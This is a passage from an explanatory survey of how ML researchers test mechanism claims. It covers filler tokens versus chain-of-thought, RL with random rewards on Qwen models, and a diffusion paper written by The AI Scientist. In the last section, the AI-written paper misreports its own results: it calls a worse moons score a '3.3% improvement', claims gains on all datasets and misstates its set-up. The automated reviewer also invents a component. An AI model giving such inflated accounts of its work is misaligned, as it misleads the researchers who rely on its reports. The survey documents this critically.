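A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones. Extra tokens therefore let it do more calculations in parallel. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, it could test different triples at different dots. A long chain of dependent calculations is harder, because a result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token, and a row of identical dots cannot store that result. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one cycle to the next.

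The rival explanation, that chain-of-thought prompting helps by giving the model more computation, thus has two versions. The first is that additional parallel calculation is enough, which researchers can test by replacing the reasoning text with dots. The second is that the model needs to store intermediate results, which dots do not test. This second version is close to the original claim that the content of the reasoning matters, except that the stored results need not make sense to a human reader.

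*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), small transformers learned this only after training on task-specific reasoning that could be split into parallel parts. The earlier null results therefore did not show a basic limit of the architecture. Pfau and colleagues also warned against extrapolating the failures of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 to larger models.

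### Training on the wrong reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* by training models on reasoning from other problems. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. For each maze, a standard search algorithm called A* produced a *trace*, a list of the squares it considered and their costs. One model learned from 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, and another from the same mazes with both traces and solutions. A third learned from the same mazes with the traces shuffled between them, so that each maze had its correct solution but an irrelevant trace. The shuffled traces are a placebo control, like random rewards in reinforcement learning.

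The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained only on solutions found a valid path in 10.0 percent of cases, the one trained with correct traces in 79.9 percent, and the one trained with shuffled traces in 83.3 percent, so shuffling the traces removed none of the gain. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained separate models on a second type of maze, from another generator. On new mazes of that type, the model trained with shuffled traces found a valid path in 89.1 percent of cases, compared with 56.2 percent for the one trained with correct traces. A program that checked each step found no valid traces in the output of the models trained on shuffled traces.

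Correct reasoning is therefore unnecessary for a large gain in this system. Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller dataset of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few, but it recovered as they swapped more and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model with correct traces. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

It is less clear what produced the gain. A shuffled trace has no relation to its maze, so training does not reward the model for writing useful information about the maze into the trace. The model may instead work out the solution internally while it writes. The traces may also help during training, since the model trained only on solutions saw far shorter examples and so received less computation per maze. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the shuffled-trace model the same trace for every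 maze at test time. If accuracy stayed at 83 percent, the content of the trace that the model writes would not affect its answer. Removing the trace would show whether the model needs the extra positions.

Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, widened the gap between the two models trained with traces on the first type of maze. The model trained with shuffled traces reached 99.5 percent, and the one trained with correct traces reached 89.6 percent. The model trained with correct traces on the second type improved from 56.2 to 89.1 percent on that type, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. If M means reasoning that follows the rules of A*, then M deteriorated in this model as the outcome improved.

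These results do not transfer directly to prompting. A small model trained on half a million examples can learn to ignore the content of a trace. The GPT-3 model that Wang and colleagues tested was given only a handful of examples, and it began to write irrelevant reasoning itself. However, Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they trained Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary language.

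### Filler tokens in recent models

Several recent models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. They switched off the models' ordinary reasoning and put the numbers from 1 to 100 before each answer, both in the ten solved examples and after the new question. The table shows percent accuracy for seven of the models.

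| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
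| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The study's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable. The researchers could not insert the filler themselves through that model's interface, so the score may reflect a selected set of responses.

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains on other tasks. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31.1 to 61.0 percent and Kimi K2's from 18.4 to 36.4 percent. On tasks that required recalling a fact and adding a number to it, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 54 to about 72 percent. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also gained from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning.

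A gain from filler does not prove that the model uses it to calculate, because the filler also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the model distributes its attention. Brauer and colleagues controlled for some of this by moving the filler in front of the question, where the model cannot yet work on the problem, and the gain disappeared.

They also took 500 pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored internal activity at the filler positions from the run on the first question into the run on the second. If the filler helped only in some general way, copying this activity should not favour any particular answer. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second, but the model gave that answer outright in only 13 percent of cases. The filler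 positions therefore contain information about the specific problem, and the model uses it.

Baherwani and colleagues obtained a different result for Qwen3-235B. On multiplication problems without solved examples, some filler still helped after they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, so the gain cannot come from working on the problem at those positions. The type of filler also matters. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruit brought multiplication accuracy close to zero because the model wrote long responses instead of short answers. An experiment with only that filler would have measured the effect of this format change and would not have shown whether the model uses filler positions for computation.

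Baherwani and colleagues describe the benefit of filler as small compared with that of ordinary reasoning on the same problems. Filler and written steps also seem to work differently inside the model. Brauer and colleagues tracked the intermediate values as a model solved systems of equations. They found the values spread over the filler dots, in much the same order as they appear across the layers when the model answers directly. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) found a similar pattern in multi-step arithmetic. This pattern agrees with the original claim, although the timing of a value doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

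### Why the result changed

The experiments do not establish that models began to benefit from filler because they became larger. The 2023 tests used multiple-choice questions and a prompt without examples of filler, while the 2026 tests mostly used arithmetic and recall, with filler in the examples. Brauer and colleagues found that Qwen 3 480B, a very large model, gained only slightly on one task and not at all on addition. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains for much smaller models on MMLU and ARC, two benchmarks that Lanham and colleagues had used. Running the 2023 prompts on recent models, and the 2026 prompts on the old ones, would show how much of the reversal comes from the models.

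The 2022 paper's conclusion about dots was reasonable for LaMDA and PaLM on the tasks it covered, but it is now false as a general statement about language models. The result of a mechanism test in this field may not hold for later models, so reports should specify the model, task and prompt it applies to.

The gain that the mechanism was meant to explain can also disappear. *From Harm to Help* (2025) finds that worked examples can make models already trained to reason perform worse, because the models copy steps from an example that resembles the new question but needs a different method. On the nested arithmetic of the 2026 study, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 percent with its reasoning switched off. If that figure is right, written steps can add almost nothing to its accuracy on that task, though they may have helped earlier models.

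## Reinforcement learning with random rewards: three explanations of one gain

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning depends on the information in its reward by assigning the reward at random and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. In one family of language models, most of the improvement in mathematics remained, and researchers still disagree about why.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem. The program gives a solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the update makes rewarded solutions more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each solution with the others in its group, meaning those written for the same problem:

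A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A is called the *advantage*. If one solution in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. The update raises the probability of every token in a solution if the solution's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

The natural mechanism claim is that this training works because the reward carries information about which solutions are correct, and M is that information.

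### The placebo control

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
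| Majority vote | its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is a full placebo. The format and incorrect rewards both still train the model to present its answer properly. Shao and colleagues note that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them may also reinforce largely sound reasoning.

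The random reward produced 74 percent of the gain from true rewards, so the model doesn't need information about correctness to improve this much on this benchmark. This doesn't show that the information contributed only the remaining 7.7 points, because the two kinds of training may work differently. The model wrote more and more of its solutions as computer code with random rewards, whereas with true rewards its use of code first rose and then fell as it became better at solving problems in words.

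In other models, the correctness signal clearly matters. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-7B made significant gains only with true rewards, and Meta's Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a study that flipped the rewards for some of the questions given to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model. The model scored 75.85 percent on MATH-500 with no rewards flipped and 72.02 percent with 40 percent flipped. It learned nothing with half of them flipped, because the reward then carries no information.

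The failure of random rewards in other model families matters in practice. Shao and colleagues found that two published training methods that use very little supervision also worked consistently on Qwen models but often not on others. But the failure does little to explain the gain, because all three of the main explanations predict it. The Llama models don't share Qwen's habit of writing code, have memorized fewer test problems, and are weaker at mathematics.

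### A baseline that depends on the prompt

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. In the post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that a prompt of irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. That is almost as large as the gain from the random reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, greatly lowers the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including the random-reward paper. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat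 a better prompt, which requires no training.

This means the three explanations may have to account for a return to normal performance rather than a new ability. It doesn't explain how a random reward could correct for a bad prompt.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

With random rewards, the advantage doesn't depend on the solution and averages zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. Even if most of the rewarded solutions happen to be correct, that wouldn't explain the gain, because most of the penalized solutions would be correct too.

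Shao and colleagues found a possible reason why the updates don't cancel. GRPO makes several updates with each batch of solutions, so the current model drifts away from the one that wrote them. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier one. To limit the drift, GRPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once ρ exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops affecting it once ρ falls below 0.8.

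While ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, only the negative ones still count, so the average update pushes the token's probability down. Below 0.8, the average update pushes it up. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, and Shao and colleagues argue that this gradually strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

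Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to write the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9 percent with code and 28.0 percent without. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 percent.

If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues used a different method and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58 percent of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

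They also induced the habit without training, by making the model begin each solution with a sentence saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, as the explanation predicts. However, irrelevant text in the prompt had raised the Qwen model's accuracy by even more. To attribute the gain to code, researchers would need to compare the Python sentence with an opening sentence unrelated to code.

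Blocking the proposed mechanism gave a mixed result. Shao and colleagues changed the rewards so that any solution containing the word "python" earned nothing. The format reward then stopped improving the model, as predicted. The incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, but its gains shrank on harder tests. They suggest that training can also strengthen other useful behaviors, such as avoiding repetition. They could not run the same test on the random reward, because a reward that penalizes code is no longer random.

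Qwen2.5-7B provides a better test of the claim that random rewards strengthen existing habits. It writes code in 92.2 percent of its solutions, but those solutions are less accurate than the ones it writes in words (39.9 percent compared with 61.5 percent). Strengthening the habit of writing code should therefore not improve its accuracy, and Shao and colleagues report clear gains from every reward except the random one.

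### Removing the clipping

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code. The other two each changed a batch size so that the model made only one update per batch, which kept ρ at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and increased the use of code. Without clipping, they produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although the runs varied a great deal and some reached high accuracy by chance.

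The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present the clipping bias as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which don't use clipping, but changed considerably under GRPO and PPO, which do. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also gave GRPO a choice between two equally good actions, and it came to favour the one that was more likely at the start. These results support the claim that the algorithm introduces a bias, but cast doubt on whether that bias reliably improves accuracy in mathematics. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the results don't show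 that clipping alone is responsible.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result when they removed clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly with the same learning rate, group size and clipping range as Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it. If accuracy can rise while outputs become more varied, the gain doesn't depend on the model repeating its usual behaviors more often.

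Chen and colleagues add a theoretical argument that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs. They calculate that, for typical settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is as likely to be positive as negative, so it largely averages out, while a bias can accumulate. If each update moved some quantity 17 units in a random direction and 1 unit in a fixed direction, then after n updates the random moves would add up to about 17√n units and the fixed ones to n, so the bias would be larger after 289 updates. Real training is more complicated, but a ratio of 17 does not rule out a bias that matters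 over hundreds of steps.

### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen's original training data included the test problems, which they call *contamination*, and that random rewards make the model recall the answers. To measure contamination, they gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the model reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows the results in percent.

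| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen memorized many of the problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by drawing on that memory.

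If contamination explains the gain, the gain should disappear on problems the model cannot have seen. AIME, an American mathematics competition, allows this comparison because it has new problems every year. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits contamination and counts against the code explanation, since a useful habit should also help with new problems. But each set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is only three problems.

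Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with a program called RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic expressions of any length. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions. True rewards improved it steadily, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy. They conclude that contamination rather than mathematical strength explains the gain on MATH-500, because a strong model should also have benefited on new problems.

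The experiment does not separate the explanations as well as this conclusion suggests. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, and the problems require long calculations rather than a choice of method. If the model often fails at them, it isn't strong on this task, so the strength explanation also predicts no gain. The clipping explanation predicts no gain too if writing code doesn't help with bare arithmetic. To isolate contamination, the experiment would need new problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

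### Inside the trained model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first tracked perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. The answers to MATH-500 problems became easier for the model to predict, while the full text became harder. For Llama and OLMo, both became harder to predict.

They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this would restore the improved answers. Copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20 but abruptly failed at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers.

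These interventions show that the units affect the improved answers, but not that the improvement comes from memory. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but any mechanism that improved the model would produce such problems. A stricter test would select the problems that the untrained model can complete from a fragment, and check whether the same units have less effect on the other problems. The comparison with Llama is also of limited use, because random rewards barely improved Llama, so there was little gain for the copied activity to restore.

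The gain on MinervaMath is hard to reconcile with contamination. Yan and colleagues studied MATH-500 and MinervaMath in detail because accuracy on these two sets changed most after training with spurious rewards. But Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete only 0.4 percent of the MinervaMath problems. Either the model remembers the answers without remembering the wording of the questions, or a large gain is possible without memorized problems.

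Accuracy also rose slightly on the clean LiveMathBench. It rose on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and existing abilities rather than memory.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems, whether or not they memorized the test. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from a stronger model, improved with random rewards. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved on them.

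Changing the training problems is the most useful of these tests because it varies strength without changing the model. The comparisons between models are less convincing. Chen and colleagues say that the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain could still come from memorized answers. Shao and colleagues did find a gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with random rewards, although it appeared only after 100 steps. Wu and colleagues found that spurious rewards barely improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its higher starting accuracy may have left less room to improve.

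The proposed reason why strength matters is also incomplete. Suppose that n of the G solutions in a group are correct. If we subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, true rewards give the correct solutions a total of

n(G − n)/G

Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this total is lost when rewards are random. With 16 solutions, the average loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, and the loss varies less with 14 correct. They use these results to explain why stronger models train more smoothly.

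But the formula for the average loss is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards destroy the entire signal on average, however strong the model is. Less variation can explain why accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct solutions as for 14. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, more of the loss comes from failing to reward correct solutions than from rewarding wrong ones, and argue that this makes improvement more likely. This distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it still doesn't explain what raises accuracy.

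### Why there is no verdict

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies in October 2026, consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and treatment of clipping. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's own prompt, while Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of a different training program. Both prompts ask for the answer in a box, but if irrelevant text can change accuracy by 19 points, small differences in wording may also matter. Clipping could strengthen the model's habit of writing code, so if one prompt leads the model to write code more often than the other, clipping might help under only one of them.

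The clipping experiments have a similar problem. Changing a batch size so that ρ stays at 1 removes the clipping, but it also changes the number of updates or the number of solutions used in each update. A difference in the result could come from the lack of clipping or from this other change. Runs with the same settings can also produce very different results, so experiments with only a few runs per condition may lead to opposite conclusions by chance.

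The explanations are also partly about different things. Clipping concerns what pushes the model in a consistent direction, contamination concerns what the model then draws on, and strength concerns which models benefit. All three could be partly right if clipping strengthens a strong model's recall of memorized answers. As with Adam, several causes may each be able to produce a gain.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

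The three explanations make different predictions if researchers vary clipping, memorization and strength independently in a single model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the obvious choice because it shows the gain. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Write 1,000 new problems that match MATH-500 in topic and difficulty, and confirm that the model can't complete them from fragments.
2. Choose half of them at random and train the model on their text and solutions until it can complete about 55 percent of them, as it can with MATH-500.
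3. Train copies of this model with random rewards on other problems, with clipping on or off. In each case, use either problems that the model solves about 12 times in 16 or problems that it solves about 4 times in 16.
4. Measure the gain separately on the memorized and the unfamiliar half of the new problems.

The random split in step 2 makes the two halves equally difficult, whereas RandomCalculation and MATH-500 differ in difficulty. The model must still get many of the memorized problems wrong before step 3, or it would have no room to improve. Researchers should switch clipping off in the objective without changing the batch sizes. They should also use Shao and colleagues' prompt throughout, so that there is a gain to explain, and report the untrained model's accuracy under several other prompts.

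All three explanations predict a gain on the memorized problems with clipping on and easier training problems. They differ on what happens when one of these conditions changes:

| Explanation | Clipping off | Unfamiliar test problems | Harder training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens the code habit | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Random rewards trigger recall | Gain | No gain | Gain |
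| Random rewards help strong models | Gain | Gain | No gain |

If removing clipping eliminates the gain, and so does switching to unfamiliar problems, clipping probably works by strengthening recall. If the gain survives each change alone but disappears when two are combined, at least two causes can each produce it, so the experiment needs to test every combination. Recording how often the model writes code would show whether a gain that depends on clipping also depends on writing code.

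The experiment requires many runs. Suppose final accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. With ten runs per condition, the difference in mean accuracy between two conditions would have a standard error of 3.6 points, small enough to distinguish a 20-point gain from no gain. The four training conditions would need 40 runs. Shao and colleagues report that one run takes about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so the total would be about 7,700 processor-hours.

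## A change invented by an AI system: two-branch denoising in The AI Scientist

Unlike in the first five cases, an AI system both invented this change and wrote the explanation for it. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that uses language models to suggest a research idea, write the code, run the experiments and write a paper about them, for less than $15 per paper. A second program then reviews the paper. Lu and colleagues closely examined one of these papers, written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. They call it "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", but its full title begins *DualScale Diffusion*.

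### The baseline and the second branch

A *diffusion model* learns to generate data by removing noise. Here each example is a point on a plane, and many points together draw a shape such as a circle or a dinosaur. Training takes a point x₀, adds random noise ε, and teaches a network to predict ε from the noisy point:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The timestep t sets the amount of noise, because a_t falls as t rises. To generate a new point, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of 100 timesteps.

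Lu and colleagues supplied the baseline network in a code template. It first converts each coordinate u into 128 numbers:

sin(25·f·u) and cos(25·f·u), for 64 values of f from 1 down to 1/10,000

This *sinusoidal embedding* makes small differences in position easier for the network to use, because sin(25u) completes a full wave every 0.25 units. The network embeds the timestep in a similar way, passes everything through layers of 256 units, and outputs the predicted noise in each direction.

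The AI Scientist added a second copy of this network. The original, now called the "global" branch, still receives x_t. The "local" branch receives an "upscaled" input, Wx_t + b, where W is a learned matrix that turns the two coordinates into four numbers. A small extra network, the *gate*, sees only the timestep and produces two weights that add up to 1:

predicted noise = w₁(t) · global(x_t, t) + w₂(t) · local(Wx_t + b, t)

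The claimed mechanism is that the global branch captures overall structure, the local branch captures fine detail, and the gate improves the generated points by shifting the balance between the branches during denoising. M is therefore the division of overall structure and fine detail between the branches.

The generated paper plots the gate's weights instead of measuring M, and reports that on the circle the global branch dominates early in denoising and the local branch matters more later. But the weights don't show how much each branch contributes, because one branch's outputs can be larger than the other's. If the global branch has a weight of 0.8 and the local branch 0.2, but the local branch's outputs are four times as large, the two contribute equally. Even a correct measure of their contributions would not show that one branch handles coarse structure and the other fine detail.

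### The results

The experiments compared generated points with real ones using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Lower is better, and identical distributions score 0.

| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, both weights fixed at 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches with gate | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
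| Run to analyse the gate's weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Two branches with improved gate (final) | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The headline result is the 12.8 percent reduction in KL divergence on the dinosaur dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. On the moons dataset, which consists of two interleaved crescents, KL divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093. The generated paper calls this rise a "3.3% improvement", and its conclusion claims reductions on all four datasets.

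Fixed weights gave the best result on the dinosaur, 17 percent below the baseline, so the largest gain did not require the gate. But fixed weights did worse than the baseline on the other three shapes. The generated paper describes these results as mixed and concludes that adaptive weighting makes the improvement more consistent.

It is unclear whether the change helps. The description of the run that analysed the gate's weights mentions no change to the network. If this run repeated the version above it, two runs of the same network differed by 0.163 on the dinosaur and 0.014 on the circle, more than the claimed gains of 0.127 and 0.009. The generated paper states that every run used a fixed random seed, which should have made identical networks score almost the same. However, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) later printed the template,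 which sets no seed. The generated paper also names the wrong graphics processors, so its other statements about the set-up may be unreliable too.

The comparison is also unequal because the final network is larger. Going by the layer sizes in the code, it has about 659,000 parameters, while the baseline has about 296,000. Average training time rose from 37 to 75 seconds. Lu and colleagues suspect that extra parameters partly explain the gain in another of the system's papers, on language modelling, but they don't raise this about the two-branch network. They do warn more generally that the system struggles to control for the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

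### The automated review and the human one

The reviewing program, which is based on GPT-4o and follows NeurIPS guidelines, gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Papers accepted at NeurIPS average about 6. The review criticises the paper for its simple datasets, extra computation, lack of theoretical justification and small number of ablations. It doesn't mention the moons result, the success of fixed weights or the number of parameters. It also says the paper doesn't clearly explain its "autoencoder aggregator", a component the network doesn't have. The phrase may come from the example review in the program's prompt.

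Lu and colleagues credit the review with a question about how the upscaling affects the local branch's input, but the review they print contains no such question. The closest thing in it is a request for a theoretical justification of the two-branch design, which an author could answer with more of the same explanation.

Lu and colleagues, who have published on diffusion models, went further in their own assessment. They accepted that the change improves performance but wrote that the reasons "may not be as explained in the paper". They saw nothing in the design that would separate global from local features, apart from what is effectively one extra linear layer. They thought the network resembled a *mixture of experts*, a design in which a gate sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes. Such a network might learn to separate coarse from fine features, but they said this needed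 more rigorous investigation. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, called the paper's interpretation "slightly unconvincing" in its announcement.

Another paper by the same system supports their doubt about the explanation. *DualDiff* also uses two branches to denoise points on a plane, but calls them experts and adds a loss term that encourages them to differ. According to its title, this design improves "mode capture", meaning that the model covers all the separate parts of a distribution. The system thus claimed different mechanisms for two similar networks. Both claims could be true, since the networks aren't identical, but the system produced each explanation easily, which is a reason to give neither much weight before a test.

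### The coding slip

The local branch uses only the first two of the four numbers that W produces. Suppose, in an invented example, that b is zero and the rows of W are (0.5, 0.2), (−0.3, 0.4), (0.1, −0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). The point (1, 2) then becomes 0.9, 0.5, −0.7 and 1.3. The code embeds 0.9 and 0.5 and ignores the rest. Lu and colleagues pointed out that the layer therefore effectively preserves the dimension of its input.

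The slip makes the description of the method false, but the explanation would still fail if it were corrected. The four numbers are weighted sums of the same two coordinates, so they add no information about the point. The network receives one point at a time, so it has no surrounding region to enlarge and examine more closely, although the word "upscaled" suggests one. Fine detail can only mean that the predicted noise changes quickly from one position to the next.

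The local branch could still be better at such detail, because W acts before the sinusoidal embedding. Let A be the first two rows of W. If a row of A has length s, the finest wave in the embedding of that number has a wavelength of 0.25/s units on the original plane. A row of length 2 would halve the wavelength to about 0.13 units, and the branch could more easily learn predictions that vary over short distances. In the example above, the rows have lengths of 0.54 and 0.50, so the local branch would have a coarser view than the global branch, with its finest waves about twice as long.

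Whether the local branch has finer inputs would therefore depend on the lengths of the two rows of A after training. The code uses PyTorch, which by default draws the entries of such a matrix between −0.71 and 0.71. Each row then has a length of at most 1, and typically about 0.58, so the local branch starts out coarser than the global one. Training can change this, but with Adam and the learning rate used here, an entry whose gradient never changed sign would move by only about 1.5 over the whole run, so a row could reach a length of about 3 at most.

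Lengths near or below 1 would refute the claim that the upscaled input provides finer detail. Lengths well above 1 would be consistent with the claim, but the advantage might be small. The 64 frequencies are closely spaced, so doubling the length of a row puts only about five of them above the global branch's highest frequency. The two unused rows of W can serve as a comparison, because they receive no gradient and stay almost exactly at their random starting values. The template doesn't save trained weights, so reading the matrix would require training the network again, which takes little more than a minute per shape.

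The extra layer could also help without making anything finer, which would be a real benefit but not the one in the mechanism claim. The baseline embeds horizontal and vertical position separately, but each row of A can mix them to produce waves along a slanted direction. That might help with a dinosaur's slanted outlines.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The measurement of W concerns only the input to the local branch. It can't show whether the branches divide the work or whether such a division improves the results. Five further tests, proposed here rather than taken from either publication, would address those questions:

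1. **A wider single branch.** Increase the baseline's layers from 256 to 408 units, which gives it about 659,000 parameters, as many as the final two-branch network.
2. **The same input for both branches.** Give the local branch x_t instead of Wx_t + b. This is a placebo control, since it keeps the second branch, the gate and nearly all of the cost.
3. **A constant gate.** Fix both weights at 0.5 at every timestep.
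4. **Coarse and fine error for each branch.** Replace one branch's output with its average over many slightly shifted copies of the noisy point, and record how much the prediction error rises. Then keep only what the averaging removed and record the error again. Repeat both steps for the other branch.
5. **Data with one scale.** Train on sixteen equal clusters of points, either evenly spaced or gathered into four separate groups of four. Only the grouped version has both a coarse and a fine arrangement to balance.

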